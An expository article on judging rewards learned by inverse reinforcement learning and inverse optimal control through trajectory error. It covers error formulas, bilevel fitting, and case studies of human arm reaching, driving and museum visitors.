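# Judging a learned reward function by how closely its policy matches human trajectories

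## What is measured when a reward is judged by trajectory error?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a person's goals from a record of their behaviour. These methods produce a reward function, which scores each situation or action, with higher scores for whatever the person seems to prefer. Engineers use reward functions to make robots and simulated drivers behave in human ways, and movement scientists use them to describe what the nervous system minimises when an arm moves. Neither group can compare the learned reward with the person's true reward, because nobody can write the true one down. Instead, they often compute the behaviour that would score highest under the learned reward and measure how far it differs from what a person actually did.

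### Reaching for a cup

When a person at a table reaches for a cup, the arm is in some state at every instant. In a simple model, that state is the angles of the shoulder and elbow and how fast each angle is changing. The actions are the torques, or turning forces, at the two joints. The dynamics, here the mechanics of a two-link arm, are the rule by which a state and an action produce the next state. A trajectory is the sequence of states from the resting hand to the cup, sometimes with the actions included. A demonstration is a trajectory produced by a person and recorded for a machine to learn from.

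A reward for this task might add points as the hand nears the cup and take points away for effort or jerkiness. (Movement scientists usually speak of a cost function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The analyst often picks the ingredients beforehand and lets the data settle only their weights:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Each φ is a measurable feature of the state s and action a, such as squared joint acceleration, and each w is its weight.

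A policy is a rule for choosing actions: in this state, apply these torques. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a policy π from a starting state as the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ:

V(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(sₜ)) ]

An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. Value adds up rewards over time, so the best action now is not always the one with the highest immediate reward. This is easy to forget when inferring a reward from someone's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) learned rewards from 52 people who played a simulated road-crossing task, and sorted the situations into ten cells by zone of the road and closeness of the cars. The learned reward was higher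 for stepping forward than for standing still in all ten cells, yet in six of them the players stood still more often than they stepped forward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the dynamics and a set of demonstrations, and looks for the reward that best explains the demonstrations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, wanted the reward because they thought it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most algorithms alternate between finding a good policy for the current guess at the reward and revising that guess based on how the policy differs from the demonstrations. The answer is rarely unique, since many rewards fit the same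 behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere.

### The test, step by step

In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) ran the whole test on a movement similar to the cup example. They used older motion-capture recordings of seated people pointing at a vertical bar, moving only the shoulder and elbow. Each person did twenty trials from each of five starting postures.

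1. Split the recordings. For each posture, the researchers drew ten of one person's trials at random to learn from and set the other ten aside.
2. Learn a reward from the first group. They supplied seven candidate costs, among them hand speed, energy, joint acceleration and change of torque. They then cut the movement into as many as eight windows of time and fitted separate weights in each.
3. Fix the reward. From here on nobody touches the weights.
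4. Optimise a policy for it. A solver searched for the torques with the lowest total cost, subject to the mechanics of the arm, the limits of the joints and the position of the bar.
5. Roll the policy out from where the person started. The simulated arm begins in the posture of the held-out recording and moves as the solver dictates; the resulting trajectory is a rollout.
6. Compare the two sequences of states, moment by moment, and average the differences over time and over recordings.

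With eight windows, the typical error in joint angle was 5.6° on the trials used for learning, 7.0° on the ten held-out trials, and 8.2° on twenty trials by a second person whose movements were not used for learning. Results from one extra person are weak evidence that the weights carry over between people. The error also varied widely with starting posture. On the held-out trials, it was 2.8° from one posture and 13.6° from another.

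Holding trials back matters here for two reasons. First, seven costs in eight windows make 56 adjustable weights, which is a lot for a movement of two joints. Second, the algorithm uses the error to learn the weights. It proposes a change to them, solves for the movement again, and keeps the change if the squared gap to the demonstrations has shrunk. Otherwise, it cuts the change to a quarter of its size and tries again, up to ten times. A small error on the training trials therefore shows, in part, only that this search worked.

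In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to fifteen people. They stated explicitly that they considered one cost function better than another if it regenerated motions closer to the recordings.

### The formulas

Write sₜ for the person's state at time step t, ŝₜ for the policy's state at the same step, and T for the number of steps. The trajectory error for one pair of trajectories is the mean squared distance between them:

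trajectory error = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŝₜ − sₜ‖²

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. If there are several held-out recordings, the analyst averages this figure over them. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the result, so it is in degrees or metres rather than squared degrees or square metres.

Research on driving more often leaves the distances unsquared. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the two usual measures, average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE):

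ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŝₜ − sₜ‖

FDE = ‖ŝ_T − s_T‖

For these two measures, the state is normally just a position on the road. Rahmani and colleagues list both under open-loop testing, which compares a prediction with a recording, but they can be calculated the same way for a closed-loop rollout, where the policy's own actions determine what it encounters next.

Suppose a simulated car is 1 metre from the human driver's position at the first time step, 2 metres away at the second and 6 at the third.

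| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ADE | (1 + 2 + 6) / 3 | 3 m |
| Mean squared error | (1 + 4 + 36) / 3 | 13.67 m² |
| RMSE | √13.67 | 3.70 m |
| FDE | distance at the last step | 6 m |

If the steps are a second apart, all four figures describe the same three seconds of driving. RMSE is higher than ADE because the last step contributes 36 of the 41 square metres in the sum of squared errors. A reader who finds "an error of 3" in one paper and "an error of 6" in another cannot rank the two models without knowing which line of the table each number belongs to.

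### Error in what?

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between two sets of values. The term doesn't specify which values are compared, and in work on learned rewards there are at least three possibilities.

Trajectory error subtracts states from states. It comes in degrees or metres, and it needs nothing beyond a recording and a rollout.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) defines behavioural error and parameter error separately. Behavioural error is a divergence between the distributions of trajectories that the expert and the learned policy produce. Parameter error is a weighted squared distance between the learned reward parameters and a reference set. Parameter error can be large even when behavioural error is zero. Suppose one reward puts weights of 1 and 2 on comfort and speed, and another puts weights of 2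 and 4. The plain squared distance between the weights is 5, but the second reward is the first one doubled, so the same policies are optimal for both and the trajectories need not differ.

Reward-value error is the difference between the reward the learned function assigns in a given situation and the reward the true function assigns there, so computing it requires knowing the true function. An and Du (2026) knew it in *DIML* because they simulated agents under payoff rules they had set themselves. They tested whether their method could recover those rules from the agents' actions, using mean squared error on differences in payoff. They reported this error separately from how well the method predicted the actions, because a model may imitate behaviour without capturing the incentives behind it.

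Arora and Doshi explain why the field tends to compare behaviour rather than rewards, even when the true reward is available. Rescaling a reward doesn't change its optimal policy, so a large difference between two rewards may not matter. Two rewards that agree nearly everywhere can also lead to considerably different behaviour if they differ at a few states. Arora and Doshi find comparing policies inadequate too, because a policy that differs from the expert's in just one state may fail the task there. They prefer to measure how much value the learned policy loses under the true reward. This can't be done with a human subject because the true reward is unknown, which is also why people turned to trajectories.

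*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) introduces "rMSE", which is easy to confuse with RMSE. rMSE is a loss for training a reward function from people's ratings of trajectories. It concerns the order in which the learned reward ranks the trajectories, not the distance between any two paths.

### Copying without a reward

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to imitate someone. It pairs each recorded state with the action the person took, and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. For continuous actions such as steering, the fitting usually minimises another mean squared error, this time between predicted and recorded actions. A clone can learn to turn right at a particular intersection, to use the example in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, but nothing in the procedure represents why anyone would want to turn right there.

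But a clone is still a policy, so an analyst can start it where the person started, let it run, and compute the same trajectory error. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) describes such a comparison. The researchers trained clones of pedestrians and drivers on recorded encounters, then compared them with reward-driven agents by running both through the same encounters.

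A clone, which uses no reward, can match people as well as, or better than, methods that learn one. Kim and colleagues tested several methods on held-out episodes of the road-crossing task and of a highway-overtaking task with 47 drivers, counting how often each method's most probable action was the one the person took. In the crossing task the clone was right 68.9% of the time, against 64.7% for the best reward-learning method and 54.9% for a standard reward-learning method. On the highway the figures were 79.4%, 71.8% and 62.9%, and a simple rule based on time to collision tied with the clone. The clone has an advantage on this measure because it is trained directly to reproduce the recorded actions. When the policies ran freely, the best reward-learning method came slightly closer than the clone to people's success rates on both tasks. These results measure actions and outcomes rather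 than distances between paths.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) write in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that, in research on how people choose routes, a clone can help predict behaviour in situations close to those in its data. But it recovers no reward, and planners should not use it to judge whether a change leaves travellers better off. A reward might at least allow new plans to be computed for a different destination or a changed road network.

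A cloned policy that assigns probabilities to actions can be converted into a reward function by setting the reward of each action to a constant times the logarithm of its probability. A theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour implies that, under mild conditions, the clone is the optimal policy for this reward if the objective includes a bonus for randomness, as it does in much of modern IRL. So an analyst could clone a driver, convert the clone into a reward, optimise that reward, and report the clone's own trajectory error as the error of a learned reward function.

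### From the error to the reward

Researchers seldom report trajectory error without interpreting it. In their 2025 experiment, Mehrdad and colleagues also tried a single fixed set of weights for the whole movement. The error on the training trials was 10.4°, against 5.6° with eight windows, and they took this as a sign that one set "might not be enough to correctly explain the intent of humans". Inferring a bad reward from high error is valid only if the error doesn't come from the solver, the model of the arm, or the assumption that people act to minimise a cost.

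In 2026 Mehrdad and colleagues predicted the reaches of all fifteen people with one cost function whose weights changed during the movement. They took the accuracy of those predictions as support for a "unified optimality principle" behind human reaching. Inferring a good reward from low error requires that no very different reward would have produced much the same paths. A conclusion about intent also requires that what people did is a fair guide to what they wanted.

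## Why do researchers use this test, and what has it shown about human movement?

Researchers compare trajectories because a person's true reward is unknown. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) first tested their method in a simulated grid world. They had written its reward themselves, so they could measure how much of that reward each learned policy failed to collect. They had no such reward for people walking around a museum gallery, so they instead measured how far simulated paths were from recorded ones.

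In robotics, the goal may be the movement itself. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet note in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (2024) that engineers planning routes for outdoor robots often know how the robot should behave, but find it much harder to write a reward that produces that behaviour. In *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach to Human Motion Modeling* (2011), Mombaur, Laumond and Truong wanted to identify what human motion optimises so that they could transfer the motion to humanoid robots. For that purpose, distance from a human trajectory measures success almost directly, even if the nervous system optimises something quite different.

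The error is also measured in degrees or centimetres, so a reader can judge a 4 cm miss at the fingertip without knowing anything about the algorithm, and can compare it with how much people vary between trials. Learned weights are harder to interpret because energy, torque and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) have different units. A large weight may multiply a tiny quantity and hardly affect the movement.

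People are tempted to compare errors from different tasks because the units are familiar. Mehrdad and colleagues, who ran the 2025 reaching experiment described above, cite an average error of 7° from an earlier study of a screwing task as an example of the field's relatively high errors. Their own errors on held-out reaches and on a second person were no lower, yet they describe an accuracy of about 8° as significantly better than earlier work, including the screwing study.

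Laboratories record the same movement many times, so researchers can usually find recordings for testing that were not used for learning. They can also test on recordings of a second person. *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait* (2025) reports such a test on walking. The researchers learned a cost function from one leg of one person, tested it on the corresponding leg of another, and measured errors in muscle force rather than position.

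Finally, trajectory error lets researchers compare methods that have little in common during training. *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems* (Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2013) describes three such methods. The first looks for a policy whose accumulated features, such as total effort, come close to the person's. The second looks for a cost function under which the person's trajectory costs less than every alternative by a margin. The third minimises the squared distance to the person's trajectory. Their internal scores aren't comparable, but each method produces a cost function, which yields a trajectory that researchers can compare with the person's.

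*Generation of human walking paths* ranks three ways of inferring a cost from the recorded paths of walking volunteers. It compares them using the discrete Fréchet distance, which is roughly the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. Such rankings give an advantage to methods that already minimise this distance during training.

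### Training on the error itself

Movement scientists and control engineers usually call the learning of a cost from behaviour inverse optimal control. In one popular version, the trajectory error is also what the algorithm minimises during training:

ω* = argmin_ω ‖s_obs − D(ω)‖²

Here s_obs is the recorded trajectory, ω is the list of weights on the candidate costs, and D(ω) is the trajectory with the lowest total cost under those weights. The weights can't be negative, and the analyst fixes their overall size, which has no effect on D(ω).

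Researchers call this approach bilevel because one optimisation runs inside another. The inner loop takes a candidate set of weights and finds the movement that is optimal under those weights for a given arm, starting posture and target. The outer loop measures the squared distance between that movement and the recorded one, then tries new weights.

Take a hand that may stop anywhere along a 10 cm line. One cost is the squared distance still to go, and the other is the squared distance travelled. With weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, the total cost of stopping at x is

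w(10 − x)² + (1 − w)x²

and the cheapest stopping point is x = 10w. Now a person stops at 7 cm. The outer loop tries w = 0.5, the inner loop returns 5 cm, and the squared error is 4 cm². With w = 0.9 the hand stops at 9 cm and the error is again 4 cm². With w = 0.7 the error is zero. If the person had stopped at 12 cm instead, no weight would have reproduced it. The search would have settled on w = 1, with an error of 4 cm². A bilevel method returns a cost function whether or not the person was minimising anything on the list.

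Bečanović and colleagues credit Katja Mombaur's group with popularising inverse optimal control in the study of human motion. The group developed its bilevel method for human walking paths and then used the resulting model to steer a humanoid robot. As Johnson and colleagues describe it, the outer loop sums the squared differences between predicted and recorded states and control inputs over the whole movement. It searches without derivatives, trying out different weights and keeping those that reduce this sum.

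This test is slow to run. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) reported in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* that a single evaluation of the error could take a few minutes. They had to solve roughly 10,000 control problems to fit twenty people.

Johnson and colleagues proposed a method that avoids the inner loop. The slope of the total cost is zero at the movement that minimizes it, so the method finds the weights that bring the slope at the recorded movement closest to zero. In the example of the 10 cm line, the slope at 7 cm is 14 − 20w, which is zero at w = 0.7, so there is no need to solve for any other movement. In simulations where they knew the true cost, the method was faster than the three older ones and recovered the cost better when the simulated system departed slightly from the assumed model.

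Methods of this type are hard to use with human recordings because, as Mehrdad and colleagues point out, they are highly sensitive to measurement noise and to errors in the model of the body. A small slope at the recorded movement also doesn't guarantee that the optimal movement under the learned function is close to it. In *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* (2026), Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues therefore kept the squared distance as the objective and looked for a faster way to minimise it.

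Their geometric approach starts with every movement that is optimal under some set of weights. With seven candidate cost functions and the overall size of the weights fixed, six numbers are enough to specify one such movement. Under suitable conditions, these movements form a smooth six-dimensional surface inside the much larger space of possible movements. ("Riemannian" refers to the geometry of curved surfaces.) A real recording normally lies off the surface, because human movement and camera measurements are noisy, and the bilevel problem amounts to finding the point on the surface nearest to the recording. Dahmani and colleagues derived a formula for how the optimal movement shifts as the weights change. The search can use it to calculate which changes in the weights will reduce the distance to the recording, instead of finding them by trial and error.

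The researchers compared the new method with an ordinary bilevel search on five arm movements by one person. The new method had an average joint-angle error of 4.2° and took 26.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.4° and 100.2 seconds for the bilevel search. The error averages seem to leave out the fifth movement, on which the error was 8.7° for the new method and 19.9° for the bilevel search. If the bilevel search's average included 19.9°, its other four errors would have to average about half a degree. All these errors are on the movements used for fitting, not on new reaches.

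### Reaching for a bar

The five movements and the recordings used by Mehrdad and colleagues came from an experiment that Berret and colleagues designed because the usual reaching experiments had not shown what the arm minimises. When people move a hand from one point to another on a table, the path is nearly straight and the speed rises and falls in a bell shape. A cost on hand jerk, a cost on changes in torque and a cost on endpoint variability each predict this well enough to be acceptable, given how much people vary from trial to trial.

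To distinguish between rival cost functions, one experiment let people choose where to end their reach. Twenty volunteers sat facing a vertical bar 2.5 m tall, looked at it, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip at any height they chose. Lightweight sticks kept the wrist still. The volunteers made 2,000 reaches from five starting postures, and a typical reach lasted about 0.7 seconds. Without a fixed endpoint, the cost functions predict different movements. In simulations, minimizing hand jerk and minimizing change in torque gave similar paths to a point but clearly different paths to a bar.

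When people were free to touch the bar anywhere, eighteen of the twenty touched much the same region each time they started from a given posture. The other two varied a great deal, one throughout the session and the other mainly in the second half.

Berret and colleagues then ran a bilevel search over eight candidate costs: angular acceleration and angular jerk at the joints, jerk at the hand, torque, change in torque, mechanical energy, neural effort, and a "geodesic" cost that favours the shortest route through the space of joint angles, with distance measured by kinetic energy. They fitted one set of weights per person across all five postures. Their error measure combined the distance between the simulated and average recorded fingertip paths with the difference in their curvature, rather than using the mean squared difference in joint angle. The researchers described the choice of metric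 as an open question in their field. They repeated the analysis with a second metric that gave less importance to features on which a person varied, and reached the same conclusions.

For fifteen of the twenty people, the search produced essentially the same pair of costs, mechanical energy and angular acceleration. On average, energy made up about 40% of a movement's total cost and joint smoothness about 35%. The researchers calculated these shares because the weights alone would have been misleading. For their most typical subject, for example, the geodesic cost had a sizeable weight but generally contributed less than 1% of the total.

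The remaining errors ranged from 1.7 to 6.5 cm per person and averaged 3.6 cm. The two erratic people had errors of 6.1 and 6.2 cm, and the cost functions inferred for them contained no energy term. Berret and colleagues took this as a sign that the method could detect people who weren't saving energy. This is reasonable, though these two could not have been identified by a large error alone, since someone else had the largest, at 6.5 cm.

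In a second analysis they fixed one mixture for everybody, with weights on energy and angular acceleration in a ratio of ten to one, and compared it with each cost on its own. The mixture left the smallest area between simulated and recorded fingertip paths. Torque alone did worst, and effort and change in torque also did badly. On where the finger touched the bar, however, the mixture came second:

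| Cost | Typical error in the point touched |
|---|---|
| Angular jerk or acceleration | about 5 cm |
| Energy and acceleration mixed | about 8 cm |
| Energy | about 11 cm |
| Effort | about 23 cm |

Minimizing acceleration alone, which favors smooth movement, predicted the endpoint best but got the path wrong. From two of the postures, people moved the finger nearly straight or along a slightly raised arc, while the predicted path curved well below the straight line. Minimizing energy alone predicted too high an arc. Combining the two criteria produced a path between these predictions, close to the recorded shape. Which criterion fits best therefore depends on whether one measures the endpoint or the path's shape, and an overall error doesn't show the trade-off between them.

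The comparison slightly favours the mixture because the researchers chose its ratio after fitting these same people. But the ratio is a single number shared across twenty people and five postures, which leaves little room for overfitting. Bad tuning probably doesn't explain the poor results for torque and effort either, because the search could include them in any proportion and they ended up contributing almost nothing to the total.

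### Other answers from the same recordings

Later groups have reanalysed these reaches and have not settled on one cost. Wochner, Driess and colleagues (2020), in *Optimality Principles in Human Point-to-Manifold Reaching Accounting for Muscle Dynamics*, replaced the simple joint torques with a six-muscle model. They tested the usual single costs and a mixture of energy and jerk on reaches from one starting posture. The mixture again matched the human fingertip paths best.

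Its timing was wrong, however. The simulated hand reached its top speed too early and the peak was too low, and a limit of one second on the movement did not cure the asymmetry. Wochner and colleagues then added a third cost, on how strongly the muscles are stimulated. This gave a realistic bell-shaped speed profile, with a peak of 0.85 m/s, and still kept the path close to the recordings. A comparison of paths alone would have passed the two-part cost. (A path here is the line that the finger draws, without regard to when it passes each point.)

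They also simulated ordinary reaches from one point to another. Nearly every cost function produced a straight path with a bell-shaped speed profile, which supports Berret and colleagues' reason for using a bar.

Mehrdad and colleagues took the analysis in another direction. Instead of changing the arm, they let the weights change during the movement, on the grounds that people may care about speed in the middle of a reach and about accuracy at the end. Their data came from only two of the twenty people. Besides the single set of weights and the eight time windows, or phases, described earlier, they tried six. The errors in joint angle, averaged over the five postures, were:

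| Phases | Weights per posture | Trials used for learning | Held-out trials, same person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10.4° | 10.9° | 11.5° |
| 6 | 42 | 6.4° | 7.7° | 7.9° |
| 8 | 56 | 5.6° | 7.0° | 8.2° |

The last two columns are the informative ones. Going from one phase to six cut the error by about three degrees on held-out trials and by slightly more on the second person. Overfitting to ten trials would not easily explain that improvement. Going from six phases to eight reduced the error on held-out trials but slightly increased it for the second person. Neither change is large compared with the spread of the results, which was about three or four degrees on held-out trials.

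The gain from extra phases also depended on the starting posture. From the fourth posture, a single set of weights already predicted held-out trials to within 3.0°, and using eight phases hardly improved on that. From the fifth, eight phases reduced the error from 18.1° to 9.3°. The third and fifth postures remained the hardest even with eight phases. Mehrdad and colleagues attribute this to the sharply bent elbow at the start, which means the joints must turn a long way to move the hand a short distance.

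Their model is much more flexible than Berret and colleagues' 2011 model. They learned separate weights for each posture, so eight phases require 56 weights per posture, or 280 for all five. Berret and colleagues described each person with eight weights, seven of them free to vary, and used the same weights for all five postures. Comparing the two groups' errors directly would be misleading in any case, because one group reports degrees at the joints and the other reports centimetres at the fingertip.

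The two groups also disagree about the cost. Angular acceleration dominated the weights that Mehrdad and colleagues learned, especially at the start and end of the reach. Energy, the largest part of the cost that Berret and colleagues found in 2011, appeared only marginally, and in only three of the five postures. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that normalisation may explain the difference. Berret and colleagues fixed one weight at one and adjusted the others around it, while Mehrdad and colleagues left all the weights free.

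This explanation is possible but incomplete. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so fixing one should affect the result only by changing the path the search takes and where it stops. Other differences could matter more. Mehrdad and colleagues fitted joint angles and velocities rather than fingertip paths, learned from a single person, and let the weights vary over time. They also reported normalised weights rather than each cost's share of the total, and the two can be very different, as they were for the geodesic cost in 2011.

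Dahmani and colleagues got a third answer. Their seven candidate costs included one that neither earlier group had included, the horizontal distance between hand and bar, added up over the whole reach. This was the dominant cost in four of the five movements, both with their new method and with the ordinary bilevel search. In the other movement, the two methods gave quite different weights, probably because the error has several local minima, which are sets of weights that no small adjustment improves.

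| Analysis | What the researchers fitted | Costs that came out on top |
|---|---|---|
| Berret and colleagues | One set of weights per person, 20 people | Energy and angular acceleration |
| Wochner and colleagues | Fixed costs and mixtures, with a model of six muscles | Energy, jerk and muscle effort |
| Mehrdad and colleagues | Weights for each posture and phase, learned from one person | Angular acceleration |
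| Dahmani and colleagues | A set of weights for each of five movements by one person | Distance from the bar |

The first two rows are compatible, since effort can play a role in a model with muscles that it can't in a model with only torques. The last two are harder to reconcile with the first. Each search can only choose from the list that the analyst supplies, and these lists differ, as do the arm models and the definitions of error. To find out how much the groups disagree about the arm, someone would have to run all four cost functions through the same arm model and score them on the same held-out reaches.

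### Two costs with nearly the same error

A later experiment shows that trajectory error can answer some questions about movement but leave others open. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, Vu, Isableu and Berret (2016) studied interaction torque, the turning force that one part of the arm exerts on the others when it swings. The nervous system can either cancel this force or use it to help the movement. Ten people were asked to touch a horizontal surface wherever they liked. They moved at three speeds, with and without a weight of 0.4 to 0.8 kg on the forearm, and made 900 reaches in all.

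The researchers tested three costs. The kinematic cost penalises jerk at the joints, regardless of the forces involved. The energetic cost penalises the work the muscles do, and the dynamic cost penalises rapid changes in torque. They also used a bilevel search to fit a composite of all three for each person. They measured error as the largest deviation of the simulated fingertip path from the recorded one, which is higher than the average deviation over the movement.

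| Cost | Largest deviation at the fingertip | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 5.5 cm | 3.2 cm |
| Kinematic | 6.2 cm | 3.4 cm |
| Dynamic | 11.4 cm | 5.3 cm |
| Energetic | 15.5 cm | 4.7 cm |

The dynamic and energetic costs did significantly worse than the kinematic and composite costs, and Vu and colleagues ruled them out as sole explanations. Within this model of the arm, somebody who minimised only energy would move visibly differently from these ten people. The composite and kinematic costs did not differ significantly, even though the composite had two extra parameters to adjust for each person, which should have given it a slight advantage. When the researchers applied a statistical penalty for the extra parameters, the two costs scored almost the same on endpoint position, 26.6 and 27.0 (lower is better), so the composite was not needed to explain the paths.

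They then compared torques, using an index of how much interaction torque helps the movement. The index is positive when the torque helps overall and negative when it hinders. In people, the average index was above 0.5 in every condition. The composite cost missed the human index by 0.18 on average, and the kinematic cost missed it by 1.49. The kinematic cost often gave a negative index, meaning the simulated muscles worked against forces that help move real arms. The penalised scores on this measure were −15.2 for the composite cost and 6.7 for the kinematic cost.

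This second comparison is convincing for two reasons. First, the search chose the composite's weights to match joint angles, not torques, so the composite had not been fitted to match torque. Second, Vu and colleagues calculated the torques from the recorded motion and a model of the limb rather than measuring them directly, so the recordings already contained the information that separated the two costs, even though a distance between paths omitted it.

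The arm studies therefore suggest that trajectory error is much better at ruling out costs than at choosing among those that remain, because different costs can lead to nearly the same movement. Torque alone and effort alone failed badly in 2011, as did energy alone in 2016. Researchers distinguished between the remaining costs by changing the task, as with the bar, or by measuring something other than the path, as with speed in 2020 and torque in 2016.

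### Visitors in a museum

Researchers now use this kind of test well beyond laboratory studies of arm movement. In an October 2026 study, Rusu and colleagues used overhead camera recordings of people in a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. They divided the floor into squares 30 cm across and let a simulated visitor stay put or step in one of four directions. They described each position with fifteen features, made up of the distance to each of thirteen exhibits and two coordinates in the room.

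They proposed a new form of reward that falls with the squared distance from one learned, ideal combination of features. They measured this distance either in ordinary flat space or in hyperbolic space, a curved space that has much more room far from its centre. They also tested the usual linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features, and a neural network. The network had 1,601 adjustable parameters, and each of the other rewards had 15.

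The researchers trained on 18 of 26 recorded visits, used four for validation, and kept four for the final test. For each of those four visitors, they ran the learned policy ten times from the visitor's starting point and calculated the average and final displacement errors. The most strongly curved hyperbolic reward had the lowest error on both measures.

Here the test compares a linear formula, a neural network and a distance in curved space on a common scale. They share no parameters, but each produces walks through the same room. The result shows that a reward with 15 parameters can match people's movement better than one with 1,601, at least when there are only 18 visits to learn from. The linear and flat rewards also had 15 parameters, so the result doesn't show that curvature reduces the number needed.

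Four test visits are very few for ranking methods. Running the policy ten times per visitor averages out the policy's randomness but doesn't add more visitors to the sample. The final displacement error is also a weak measure here, because every visit in the analysis ended where it began, at the exit, and a simulated visitor who never left the doorway would have scored almost perfectly. The average error is the better measure because it would have been high for a visitor who missed the exhibits.

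Rusu and colleagues also compared policies by the true reward in the simulated grid world, where the hyperbolic forms again did best. In the museum, they examined whether closeness to one exhibit changed the learned value of closeness to another. For all 78 pairs of exhibits, they compared the strength of this effect with how strongly visitors who approached one exhibit also tended to approach the other. The two were positively related for the hyperbolic rewards and essentially unrelated for the linear and flat ones, even after the researchers accounted for the distance between the exhibits. This comparison connects a specific feature of the reward to a specific habit of the visitors, which a displacement error could not do. However, both measures come from the same small set of walks.

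## How is the error computed, and what does squaring it favour?

The trajectory error of a learned reward function depends on which quantities the analyst compares, at which moments, for how long and over how many rollouts. Any of these choices can change the error by more than a better reward would. Squaring the distances favours policies that stay close to the average human path, even if no person ever takes that path.

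### Quantities and units

Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, simulated drivers following another car through city traffic in Stuttgart. Their driver models were formulas for acceleration, not learned rewards, but the test was the same. They started the simulated car where the real one had started, let it follow the recorded leader, and compared its gap to the leader with the real car's gap. They used the gap instead of the speed because a simulated car that keeps the right gap must also have roughly the right speed, whereas small errors in speed can add up to a large error in the gap.

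The gap error was measured in three ways. Relative error divides each miss by the recorded gap, so simulating a gap of 10 m when the recorded gap was 5 m counts as a 100% error, while the same 5 m miss at a recorded gap of 100 m counts as 5%. Absolute error divides by the average gap over the whole drive, which gives more weight to misses at long distances. Mixed error is a compromise between the two. On one of the three recorded drives, the better of two models had a relative error of 18.0%, a mixed error of 13.0% and an absolute error of 11.2%.

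Kesting and Treiber refitted both models for each error measure. The better model's estimate of the driver's desired speed stayed at about 16 m/s, while the other's was 70, 26 or 46 m/s, depending on the measure. Anyone who trains on trajectory error, as in the bilevel method, could likewise learn different parameters from the same drive by redefining the error.

When a state combines several quantities, the choice of units affects how much each one counts towards the squared error. Suppose a simulated car is 1 m out of position and its heading is off by 10°. With the angle in degrees, the squared error is 1 + 100 = 101. In radians, 10° is about 0.17, and the squared error is 1.03. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) learned rewards for an automated car's planner and used a distance that combines forward position, sideways position and heading, with a discount for later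 moments. Such a distance cannot be converted back into metres. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (2018) avoids the problem by reporting separate RMSEs for position, lane offset and speed.

### Timing and horizon

Trajectory error compares the policy's state with the human driver's at the same instant. A car that follows exactly the right path at 10 m/s, but one second late, is always 10 m behind the human driver, so its squared error is 100 m². A second car keeps perfect time but drives 2 m into the oncoming lane, and its squared error is 4 m². The dangerous car's error is 25 times smaller. Without squaring, the errors would be 10 m and 2 m, so the ranking would still be wrong, but by a factor of five.

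*Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to compare the paths every 10 m along the road instead of at equal times. The late car then has no error, and the other car is still 2 m out. Time-warping, which stretches one recording to fit another, also avoids penalising delays. But a one-second delay can be serious at a junction, so it makes sense to report path and timing errors separately instead of dropping one.

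The horizon is the length of time over which the analyst compares the trajectories. A simulated car that drives 0.5 m/s too fast is 2.5 m ahead after 5 seconds and 10 m ahead after 20. The same fault therefore gives a mean squared error of about 2 m² over the shorter drive and 33 m² over the longer one.

The horizon can also affect which method looks better. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) plots error against horizon for several simulated drivers. A behavioural clone did best at short horizons but then began to accumulate error, while policies from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) were more stable. GAIL trains a policy to produce trajectories that a classifier, trained alongside it, cannot distinguish from human ones.

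### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Rahmani and colleagues describe an open-loop policy as one that produces a whole trajectory from its first observation, and a closed-loop policy as one that gets a new observation at every step. Rosbach and colleagues put their car back on the human driver's recorded path after every planning cycle, so a mistake in one plan could not change where the next one started.

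In a closed-loop test, the car is not returned to the human driver's path after an error. If a behaviour-cloned policy steers slightly too far left, the car reaches a position that the driver never occupied. The policy has learned only from states that people visited, so its next action is less reliable and may take the car further away. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022) attributes this accumulation of error to covariate shift, a difference between the states in training and those in the test. Closed-loop training reduces the problem. With GAIL, for example, the error grows only in proportion to the horizon, but the method has to run a simulator during training.

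A policy computed from a reward is partly protected against drift, because an optimiser can plan from any state, including one at the edge of the road. This helps only if the reward is sensible there, and demonstrations contain little information about places people avoid.

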